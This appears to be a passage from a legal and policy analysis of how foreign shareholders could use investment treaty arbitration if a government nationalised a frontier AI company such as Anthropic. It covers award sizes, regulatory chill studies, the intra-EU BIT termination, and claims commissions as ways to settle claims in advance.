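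Successful investors receive about 25% of what they claim on average, according to UNCTAD. At that rate, the fund from C would receive $10 billion. The average is a poor guide to the fund's case, though, because many investors claim profits from projects they never finished, whereas the fund could point to the price at which investors bought and sold L's shares. If A openly took those shares and had no defence, the fund might recover nearly all of their value.

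| Award or claim | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Median award, 2015–2024 | $40 million |
| Average award, 2015–2024 | $233.9 million |
| *Crystallex v Venezuela* (2016) | $1.2 billion |
| *Tethyan v Pakistan* (2019), including interest | $5.8 billion |
| *ConocoPhillips v Venezuela* (2019) | $8.7 billion |
| Claim by the fund from C for 5% of L | $40 billion |
| *Yukos* awards (2014) | $50 billion |

The fund owns only 5% of L, but its stake is worth a thousand times the median award and 80% as much as the *Yukos* awards. The three companies that won those awards had owned most of a country's leading oil company. Two funds with stakes this size and treaty protection could together claim more than the largest award in history.

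### The United States as respondent

The most valuable AI companies are American, and no tribunal is publicly known to have ordered the United States to compensate an investor under an investment treaty. Investors have brought more than twenty claims against it. TC Energy, a Canadian pipeline company, sought over $15 billion after President Biden revoked the permit for its Keystone XL oil pipeline. The tribunal dismissed the case in 2024 for lack of jurisdiction.

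The United States may have come closest to losing in *Loewen v United States* (2003). A Mississippi jury had ordered Loewen, a Canadian funeral company, to pay $500 million in a dispute with a local competitor. The tribunal called the trial a disgrace but rejected Loewen's claim, partly because the company had settled instead of pursuing every appeal. It also held that it had lost jurisdiction when Loewen transferred its business to an American company. Abner Mikva, the arbitrator appointed by the United States, later recalled officials telling him that if the country lost the case, it could lose its trade agreement with Canada and Mexico.

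Political pressure may explain the American record, but there are simpler possible explanations. Few large foreign investors in the United States have a treaty to sue under, and foreign investors can go to the American courts instead. Most of the cases also concerned regulations, trade measures or court proceedings rather than the open seizure of a company. The record would therefore be weak evidence of GIC's chances if the United States took its shares in Anthropic.

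### Evidence that claims deter regulation

Critics of investment treaties argue that governments abandon or delay good policies for fear of claims, an effect known as regulatory chill. New Zealand's plan for plain cigarette packaging is a well-known example. In 2013, while Philip Morris Asia was suing Australia over a similar law, the New Zealand government said it would have to manage "some legal risks". It passed its own law in September 2016, after Australia had won. New Zealand wanted the policy throughout, so the threat of a claim seems to have delayed the law but not prevented it.

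Other countries also delayed new rules on tobacco packaging. *Does investor-state dispute settlement lead to regulatory chill?* (Berge and Berger, 2019) mentions similar accounts from Chile, Norway, Togo and several other countries. It draws partly on *The Social Cost of International Investment Agreements* (Tobin, 2018), which examined tobacco disputes in Australia and Latin America. But Berge and Berger also report that Canada and the United States kept their bans on harmful chemicals despite claims, and that South Africa kept its affirmative action policies when an Italian mining company sued.

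Individual examples cannot show how common the effect is, because researchers may choose cases where a government backed down. Carolina Moehlecke's *The Chilling Effect of International Investment Disputes* (2020) tested for it more systematically by comparing anti-smoking rules that investors had challenged with related rules they had not. According to PoliSciData's summary of the article, *Investment Disputes Hit Anti-Smoking Rules*, governments took significantly longer to adopt two of the challenged rules. Moehlecke found no such delay for the unchallenged rules. Rich and poor countries both delayed, but they delayed different policies.

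The same governments faced the same tobacco companies across all the rules, so if they had lost interest in tobacco control, they would probably have delayed the unchallenged rules too. The comparison suggests that governments react to specific legal threats, and that one claim does not make them stop regulating a whole industry.

The evidence on environmental rules is more mixed. In *Do Investor-State Dispute Settlement Cases Influence Domestic Environmental Regulation?*, Berge and Berger (2021) found that the negative association between claims and new regulation was stronger in states with capable bureaucracies than in states with weaker ones. Their 2019 draft, which covered 855 investor claims against 112 countries between 1990 and 2017, including 133 that challenged environmental measures, found no overall deterrent effect from pending or lost cases. It also found that states with weak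 bureaucracies tended to regulate more as claims against them accumulated.

Berge and Berger's explanation is that capable states have officials who check new laws for legal risk, and that these checks delay the laws when a case is pending. In the draft, they suggest that some delay may simply be sound risk management. A government able to run an AI project would probably have such officials too.

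Garcia Sanchez (2023) analysed 25 years of disputes in *Defrosting Regulatory Chill* and questioned the common view that claims deter governments from changing energy policy.

Moehlecke, Thrall and Wellhausen (2023), in *Global Value Chains as a Constraint on Sovereignty*, identified 371 investor claims filed between 1987 and 2017 that each challenged a specific regulation. They then checked whether the regulation had survived until 2018. Governments had abandoned or changed it in the investor's favour in 88 cases (24%) and kept it in 45%. The researchers could not establish what had happened to the regulation in the rest.

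Governments changed the disputed policy in 35% of the cases that investors won, but also in 20% of the cases that the state won. These changes are surprising because treaties normally require a losing state only to pay compensation, not to change its policy. Moehlecke and colleagues suggest that states change policy when the investor matters to international supply chains. They found that a new claim substantially reduces the host state's trade in the parts and services that companies use to make other products.

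The 24% figure probably overstates how often claims cause a change of policy. Governments change laws for many reasons, and the study counted a law as abandoned even if it had simply expired. One Argentine emergency law, which expired in 2018, accounted for 32 of the claims.

### From ordinary regulation to a takeover

None of these studies can predict how a government would treat a claim over the takeover of a frontier AI company. Their data come mostly from ordinary regulation, such as packaging rules and environmental standards, which researchers can compare because many countries adopt them. Takeovers of strategic companies are rare, and each happens under unusual political conditions. The studies also count only rules that governments adopted or abandoned, so they miss plans that a minister drops before they become public. They would also miss a government's decision to use a temporary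 order instead of a transfer of shares because its lawyers considered that safer.

In a simple model by Moehlecke and colleagues, a state goes ahead with a measure if it expects the benefit to exceed the combined cost of arbitration and disrupted trade. Suppose A plans to take L without paying anyone, and only the fund from C can bring a treaty claim. If A thinks the fund has a 50% chance of winning $40 billion, the expected cost is $20 billion, or 2.5% of L's value. That would hardly deter a government that believed L endangered the public. If treaty-protected investors owned 40% of L, with the same chance of winning, the expected cost would be $160 billion, and the finance ministry would object.

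The claim would deter A even less if A intended to pay every shareholder the market price. The purchase would cost $800 billion, and the treaty would add little to that beyond legal fees and perhaps some interest. Investment treaties therefore put the most pressure on governments that want to pay less than the market price.

Trade retaliation by the investor's home state can work much faster than a claim. China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories in October 2025, and the Dutch minister suspended his order within seven weeks. Wingtech had still not publicly filed its treaty claim more than a year later. The Anglo-Iranian boycott and the American trade measures against Argentina also worked through economic pressure outside the courts.

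The fund from D might therefore get a better deal than the fund from C, even though no treaty protects it. If D makes components for A's chips or supplies much of its energy, A may settle with D quickly to keep those supplies coming. But D might drop the fund's claim in return for access to P's models.

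## How states could prevent or settle claims in advance

Before anyone files a claim, the founders of a joint project could deal with many foreign shareholders by buying them out, changing the treaties that allow them to sue, or creating a special body to value and pay their claims. A buyout needs the shareholder's consent, and the other two methods normally need the consent of the shareholder's home state.

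### Buying shareholders out

China General Nuclear (CGN), a Chinese state company, held 20% of Britain's Sizewell C nuclear project under a 2015 deal. In 2022 the British government paid CGN to leave. Estates Gazette's *Government to pay £100m to buy out China's Sizewell C stake* reports that the payment was about £100 million and reflected what CGN had invested. The exact price is confidential, and the business secretary refused to give it to a parliamentary committee, according to City A.M.'s *Shapps refuses to confirm fee for buying out China's Sizewell C stake*. CGN is not known to have brought a treaty claim.

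Refunding an investor's spending made some sense for a power station that nobody had built yet. A refund would not satisfy the fund from C if it had bought its $40 billion stake in L for $4 billion. But the fund might accept less than $40 billion to avoid years of arbitration. If it thinks it has a 50% chance of winning the full amount, any offer above $20 billion leaves it better off, ignoring interest and legal costs.

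A shareholder who knows that the government can take its shares anyway is not entirely free to refuse, but tribunals tolerate considerable pressure. Aminoil, whose oil concession Kuwait later nationalised, agreed in 1973 to pay Kuwait more. It later argued that it had done so only because Kuwait threatened to shut down its operations. The tribunal held in 1982 that Aminoil had still made a choice, because it thought it could live with the new terms even though it disliked them. In *Desert Line*, where the tribunal disregarded the settlement, Yemen had put the company under physical as well as financial pressure.

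Whether a sale stands probably depends most on what A threatens. If A threatens to nationalise L at fair market value should the fund refuse to sell, the sale should stand, because the treaty allows such a nationalisation. If A threatens to take the shares for nothing or to arrest L's executives, the fund could later argue that its consent was invalid. A would also want the fund to expressly waive its treaty claims in the sale contract.

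A does not need every shareholder to agree if it buys L through a merger, as a private company could. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, a merger can generally go ahead if holders of a majority of the voting shares approve it. The remaining shareholders must then take the agreed price or ask a court to determine the fair value of their shares. The fund from C could not block such a merger because it owns only 5% of L. It would also struggle to argue that the merger was expropriation, unless it could show that A had forced L's board to accept. The main drawback for A is the price, because L's shareholders have little reason to approve a sale for less than $800 billion.

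### Amending, interpreting and ending treaties

A and C could amend their treaty, for instance by adding a security exception that tribunals must accept. This is the clearest method, but it usually requires ratification in both countries, and C would want something in return.

A joint interpretation is quicker than amending a treaty. Under the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), tribunals had to follow any interpretation that the three governments adopted together. In July 2001 their trade ministers issued a note declaring that the agreement's promise of fair and equitable treatment required no more than the minimum standard in customary law. Several investors, including Methanex, were already suing for breach of that promise. Sir Robert Jennings, a former president of the International Court of Justice who advised Methanex, thought it deeply unfair for governments to change the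 meaning of a rule during a case. The *Pope & Talbot* tribunal said that the note looked more like an amendment than an interpretation. But in *ADF Group Inc. v United States of America* (2003), a Canadian steel company's claim over a highway project, the tribunal accepted the note as binding because it considered that nobody had more authority to interpret a treaty than the states that made it.

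The US-Singapore agreement also makes the two governments' joint interpretations binding on tribunals. The governments could use one to say that a cap on training compute is not indirect expropriation, but they could hardly deny that transferring all of a company's shares to the state is expropriation, because that would contradict the agreement's text.

States can also exclude a subject from arbitration. After Philip Morris sued Australia over plain packaging, the states negotiating the Trans-Pacific Partnership agreed that any member could refuse to arbitrate investors' claims against its tobacco control measures, even after a claim had been filed. The clause leaves claims between governments in place. The agreement that replaced the partnership in 2018, without the United States, kept it. A similar clause for frontier AI would need to define carefully what it covers. If it covered only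 models trained with more than 10²⁷ operations, the fund from C could argue that L's chips, contracts and smaller models were still protected.

NAFTA had a milder restriction for taxes. The home state and the host state could block a claim that a tax was an expropriation by agreeing that it was not, as the tribunal in *Corn Products v Mexico* noted in a decision published by ICSID. A and C could copy this rule for AI measures. C could then judge each takeover on its facts instead of giving up all claims in advance.

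Most investment treaties have a sunset clause that keeps protecting existing investments after the treaty ends, often for ten to twenty years according to Linklaters' *EU Member States sign treaty to terminate intra-EU BITs*. If A ended the treaty on its own, the fund's stake would therefore remain protected long after the takeover. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The EU Termination Agreement and Sunset Clauses* (2022) calls this an "entrenchment effect". To end that protection sooner, A and C would have to agree to remove the sunset clause as well.

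### How EU states ended investor claims against each other

The EU's attempt to cancel sunset clauses, the largest so far, began with a dispute over health insurance. Slovakia opened its market to private insurers in 2004, and the Dutch insurer Achmea set up a subsidiary there. In 2007 Slovakia banned insurers from distributing their profits. Its Constitutional Court overturned the ban in 2011, but Achmea had already started arbitration in Frankfurt, and the tribunal awarded it €22.1 million in 2012.

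Slovakia asked the German courts to set the award aside, and they referred the matter to the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice. In *Slowakische Republik v Achmea BV* (2018), it ruled that EU law does not allow member states to let each other's investors sue them in this way. The reason was that an arbitral tribunal may have to interpret EU law but, unlike a national court, cannot ask the Court of Justice what that law means. The German courts then annulled Achmea's award.

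In *Komstroy* (2021), the Court extended this rule to the Energy Charter Treaty, as Agence Europe reported. The dispute was between a Ukrainian energy trader and Moldova, neither of which was in the EU, but the arbitration took place in Paris.

Twenty-three EU member states signed the *Agreement for the Termination of Bilateral Investment Treaties* (2020), which ends the BITs between them and cancels the sunset clauses, including those of BITs that had already ended. Investors cannot rely on these BITs for any arbitration begun after the *Achmea* judgment. Cases that had fully finished by then stay closed. An investor with a pending case begun before the judgment could suspend it and ask for talks under an impartial facilitator, or drop it and go to the national courts even if the normal deadline had passed. The states also promised to ask courts, including those outside the EU, not to enforce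 awards made under these BITs.

The Dutch company ASML's stake of about 11% in the French AI developer Mistral illustrates what protection an investor from one EU state still has in another. ASML invested another €400 million in September 2026 to keep its share from shrinking, according to Techzine's *ASML maintains stake in Mistral with 400 million*. At Mistral's new valuation of €21 billion, the stake is worth about €2.3 billion.

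If France took over Mistral, ASML would have no treaty claim and would have to sue in the French courts. EU law does not forbid nationalisation, but ASML could rely on the EU's rules on free movement of capital and on the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which requires "fair compensation" in good time when a state takes property. The French courts could refer questions to the Court of Justice, so they would not necessarily decide the case alone, but ASML would have no arbitral award to enforce abroad. Samsung, which led the same funding round, could still rely on France's treaty with South Korea, which the termination agreement does not affect.

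Outside the EU, courts have mostly refused to apply *Achmea* and *Komstroy* when investors try to collect awards. Courts in Singapore, Britain and the United States ruled for investors in early 2026, according to Freshfields' *Three jurisdictions, one message* (2026). In one decision, a Singapore court held that declarations by a majority of EU states had not modified the Energy Charter Treaty. In June the US Supreme Court declined to hear Spain's appeal against a similar ruling, according to Mealey's *High Court Denies Spain's Petition For Review Of Intra-EU Arbitration Cases* (2026).

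Courts inside the EU are more favourable to states. In October 2026 a Belgian court accepted Spain's arguments against a fund trying to collect an arbitration award, and Spain recovered €75.7 million, according to Economía Digital's *España logra una victoria judicial en Bélgica por los laudos renovables* (2026).

However, the argument that paying such awards is unlawful state aid may soon fail. In November, Athanasios Rantos, an adviser to the Court of Justice, rejected it in a case about an award of roughly €178 million against Romania. He distinguished giving a company an advantage from repairing harm the state has caused (Sánchez de la Cruz, 2026, *La UE tumba la excusa de Sánchez para seguir impagando los laudos*). The Court has not yet ruled and need not follow his opinion.

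The Energy Charter Treaty has been harder to escape than the BITs because it has members outside the EU. The EU left it in June 2025, but its sunset clause lasts twenty years. Clyde & Co's *Spotlight on Investment Arbitration in Spain* (2025) notes that lawyers dispute whether the clause still protects EU investors against EU states. P's founders would face a similar problem if some of them belonged to a multilateral treaty with countries outside the project.

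### Claims commissions and lump-sum settlements

Governments can also move claims to a special tribunal and set aside money to pay its awards. The main precedent is the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal. When the United States released Iran's frozen assets in 1981, Iran agreed to put $1 billion of them into a security account to pay successful American claimants, according to a 1986 opinion from the tribunal. Algeria's central bank controlled the account as a neutral party, and Iran had to refill it whenever the balance fell below $500 million.

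This solved much of the collection problem that the Yukos shareholders still face. American claimants received more than $2 billion in all without having to search for Iranian property. But Iran stopped refilling the account in late 1992, and in December 2000 the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal found that it had broken its duty to maintain the balance.

The American government also had to stop its citizens from suing Iran in American courts. Dames & Moore, an engineering company, claimed about $3.4 million for work on a planned Iranian nuclear plant and had obtained a court order freezing Iranian bank assets. The president cancelled such orders and suspended the lawsuits. In *Dames & Moore v Regan* (1981) the Supreme Court upheld both steps, reasoning that Congress had long accepted presidents settling claims against foreign governments and that the company could take its claim to the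 new tribunal. The Court did not decide whether the United States would owe compensation if suspending the lawsuit left the company worse off.

A lump-sum settlement is simpler. The host state pays the home state a fixed amount, and the home state divides it among its investors. In 1979 China agreed to pay $80.5 million for American property it had taken after the 1949 revolution. An American commission had valued the claims at about $197 million, so the owners received about 41% of that, without interest. They had waited thirty years and had no treaty under which they could sue for more.

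P's founders could combine the two methods. Suppose they deposit $40 billion, half the combined value of the stakes held by the funds from C and D, with a neutral central bank and create a commission to value L. The founders must refill the account whenever it falls below $20 billion, and a fixed share of P's revenue goes into it, much as Iran's oil buyers paid Anglo-Iranian 10 cents a barrel. The commission values L once for everyone, which avoids contradictory results like those in the *Lauder* and *CME* cases, and pays the funds in instalments with interest.

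The fund from D would gain most from this arrangement, because it could not otherwise arbitrate and P might have immunity in national courts. The fund from C would trade an existing claim for faster and more certain payment. Both funds might go unpaid if P's members stopped refilling the account. The treaty could reduce that risk by letting unpaid claimants seize P's commercial property, which Iran's agreement with the United States did not clearly allow.

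### Whether states can remove investors' rights

If C agrees to send its fund's claim to the commission, the fund may object that the claim is not C's to give away. Lawyers disagree about whether investment treaties give rights to investors or only let investors enforce rights that belong to their home states.

American corn syrup producers brought claims against Mexico over its tax on soft drinks. Mexico argued that the tax was a lawful countermeasure because the United States had broken its promise to admit Mexican sugar. A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act by which one state responds to another's breach. It can remove only the rights of the state that committed the breach, so two tribunals had to consider whose rights the tax had affected, and they reached opposite answers.

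The tribunal in *Archer Daniels Midland v Mexico* (2007) thought that NAFTA's promises existed only between the governments, and that investors were beneficiaries with a procedural right of their own to start an arbitration. It relied on statements by all three NAFTA governments and on *Loewen*, which said that investors enforce "what are in origin the rights of Party states". Mexico still lost this argument because the tribunal found that the tax was disproportionate and was not really meant to make the United States comply.

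The tribunal in *Corn Products v Mexico* (2008) held that investors have rights of their own. It thought it would be odd for governments to let a company sue in its own name, and keep the money, for a wrong done only to its home state. The home state does not control the case, and the investor can even make arguments that its government opposes, as GAMI did when it sued over the Mexican sugar mills. The tribunal added that lawyers had needed the fiction behind diplomatic protection only because individuals could not bring international claims. It read *Loewen* narrowly, as a remark about where the rights had come from. Zachary Douglas, the dissenting arbitrator in *Kappes*, similarly writes in his book on investment claims that the home state has no legal interest in the investor's claim.

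The *Corn Products* reasoning explains more of how investment arbitration works, but it does not imply that investors' rights are permanent. States could change a treaty that gives rights to investors, just as parliaments can repeal laws that give people rights. It is harder to determine whether a change can apply to an investor that relied on the treaty when it bought its shares, or to a takeover that has already happened.

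| When A and C withdraw the right to claim | If the rights belong to the fund | If the rights belong to C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the fund buys its shares | The fund has no claim | The fund has no claim |
| After it buys them but before the takeover | Disputed, especially if the treaty has a sunset clause | The fund probably has no claim |
| After the takeover but before the fund files | The fund probably keeps its claim | C can probably give up the claim |
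| After the fund files | The fund keeps its claim | The fund probably keeps its claim |

Even if the rights belong to C, the investor's procedural right is stronger once it files a claim. The *Archer Daniels Midland* tribunal said that an investor which files a claim accepts the host state's offer to arbitrate and forms an agreement with it. Once both sides have consented, the ICSID Convention also prevents either from withdrawing its consent alone. C and A might try to end a pending case together, as the EU states did, but a tribunal outside the EU would probably resist. The *Archer Daniels Midland* tribunal left open whether the NAFTA governments could suspend the procedural right before a claim was filed, and Mexico pointed out that the United States and Canada had done so in an agreement on timber exports.

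On either view, a claims commission is easier to defend than outright cancellation. If the commission paid full market value, the fund would lose little besides its choice of tribunal. If C accepted 41 cents on the dollar, the fund would have reason to sue C in C's own courts for the rest, and *Dames & Moore* leaves open the possibility of such a suit in the United States.

### Why the project would need C's consent

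A and B could write any of these changes into the treaty that creates P, but under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, that treaty could not impose obligations on other states or take away their rights without their consent. If A and B ended their investment treaty, L could no longer use it to sue B over the $20 billion subsidiary. But the fund from C would still have its $40 billion claim against A, because that claim depends on a treaty between A and C.

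A therefore has a financial reason to invite C into the project. C might agree to send its investors' claims to the commission in return for votes in P, access to P's models or a share of P's profits. The bargain is simplest if C's government owns the fund, because the same government then gives up the claim and receives the benefits. If the fund belongs to private pensioners, C gains influence while the pensioners bear any loss, and they may demand compensation from C.

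Settling with D would be legally simpler, because D could give up a diplomatic protection claim without asking its fund. The fund could still sue in A's courts unless A's own law prevented it. Japan could similarly drop a claim made on SoftBank's behalf under the friendship treaty between Japan and the United States.

To avoid arbitration, an American-led project would benefit most from inviting Singapore and South Korea, because their investors could bring treaty claims over their stakes in Anthropic. Inviting Britain or Japan might help the project in other ways, but their investors have no such claims. If the United States promised Singaporean shareholders a better price than South Korean ones, the South Koreans could demand the same price under most-favoured-nation treatment.

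No project could invite every shareholder's home state. Some of Anthropic's stock-market shareholders may come from the forty or so countries that have bilateral investment treaties with the United States. Negotiating with all of those governments to remove a few small claims would cost more than it saved. The project could instead pay these shareholders the market price and negotiate treaty changes only with the countries that have the largest stakes.
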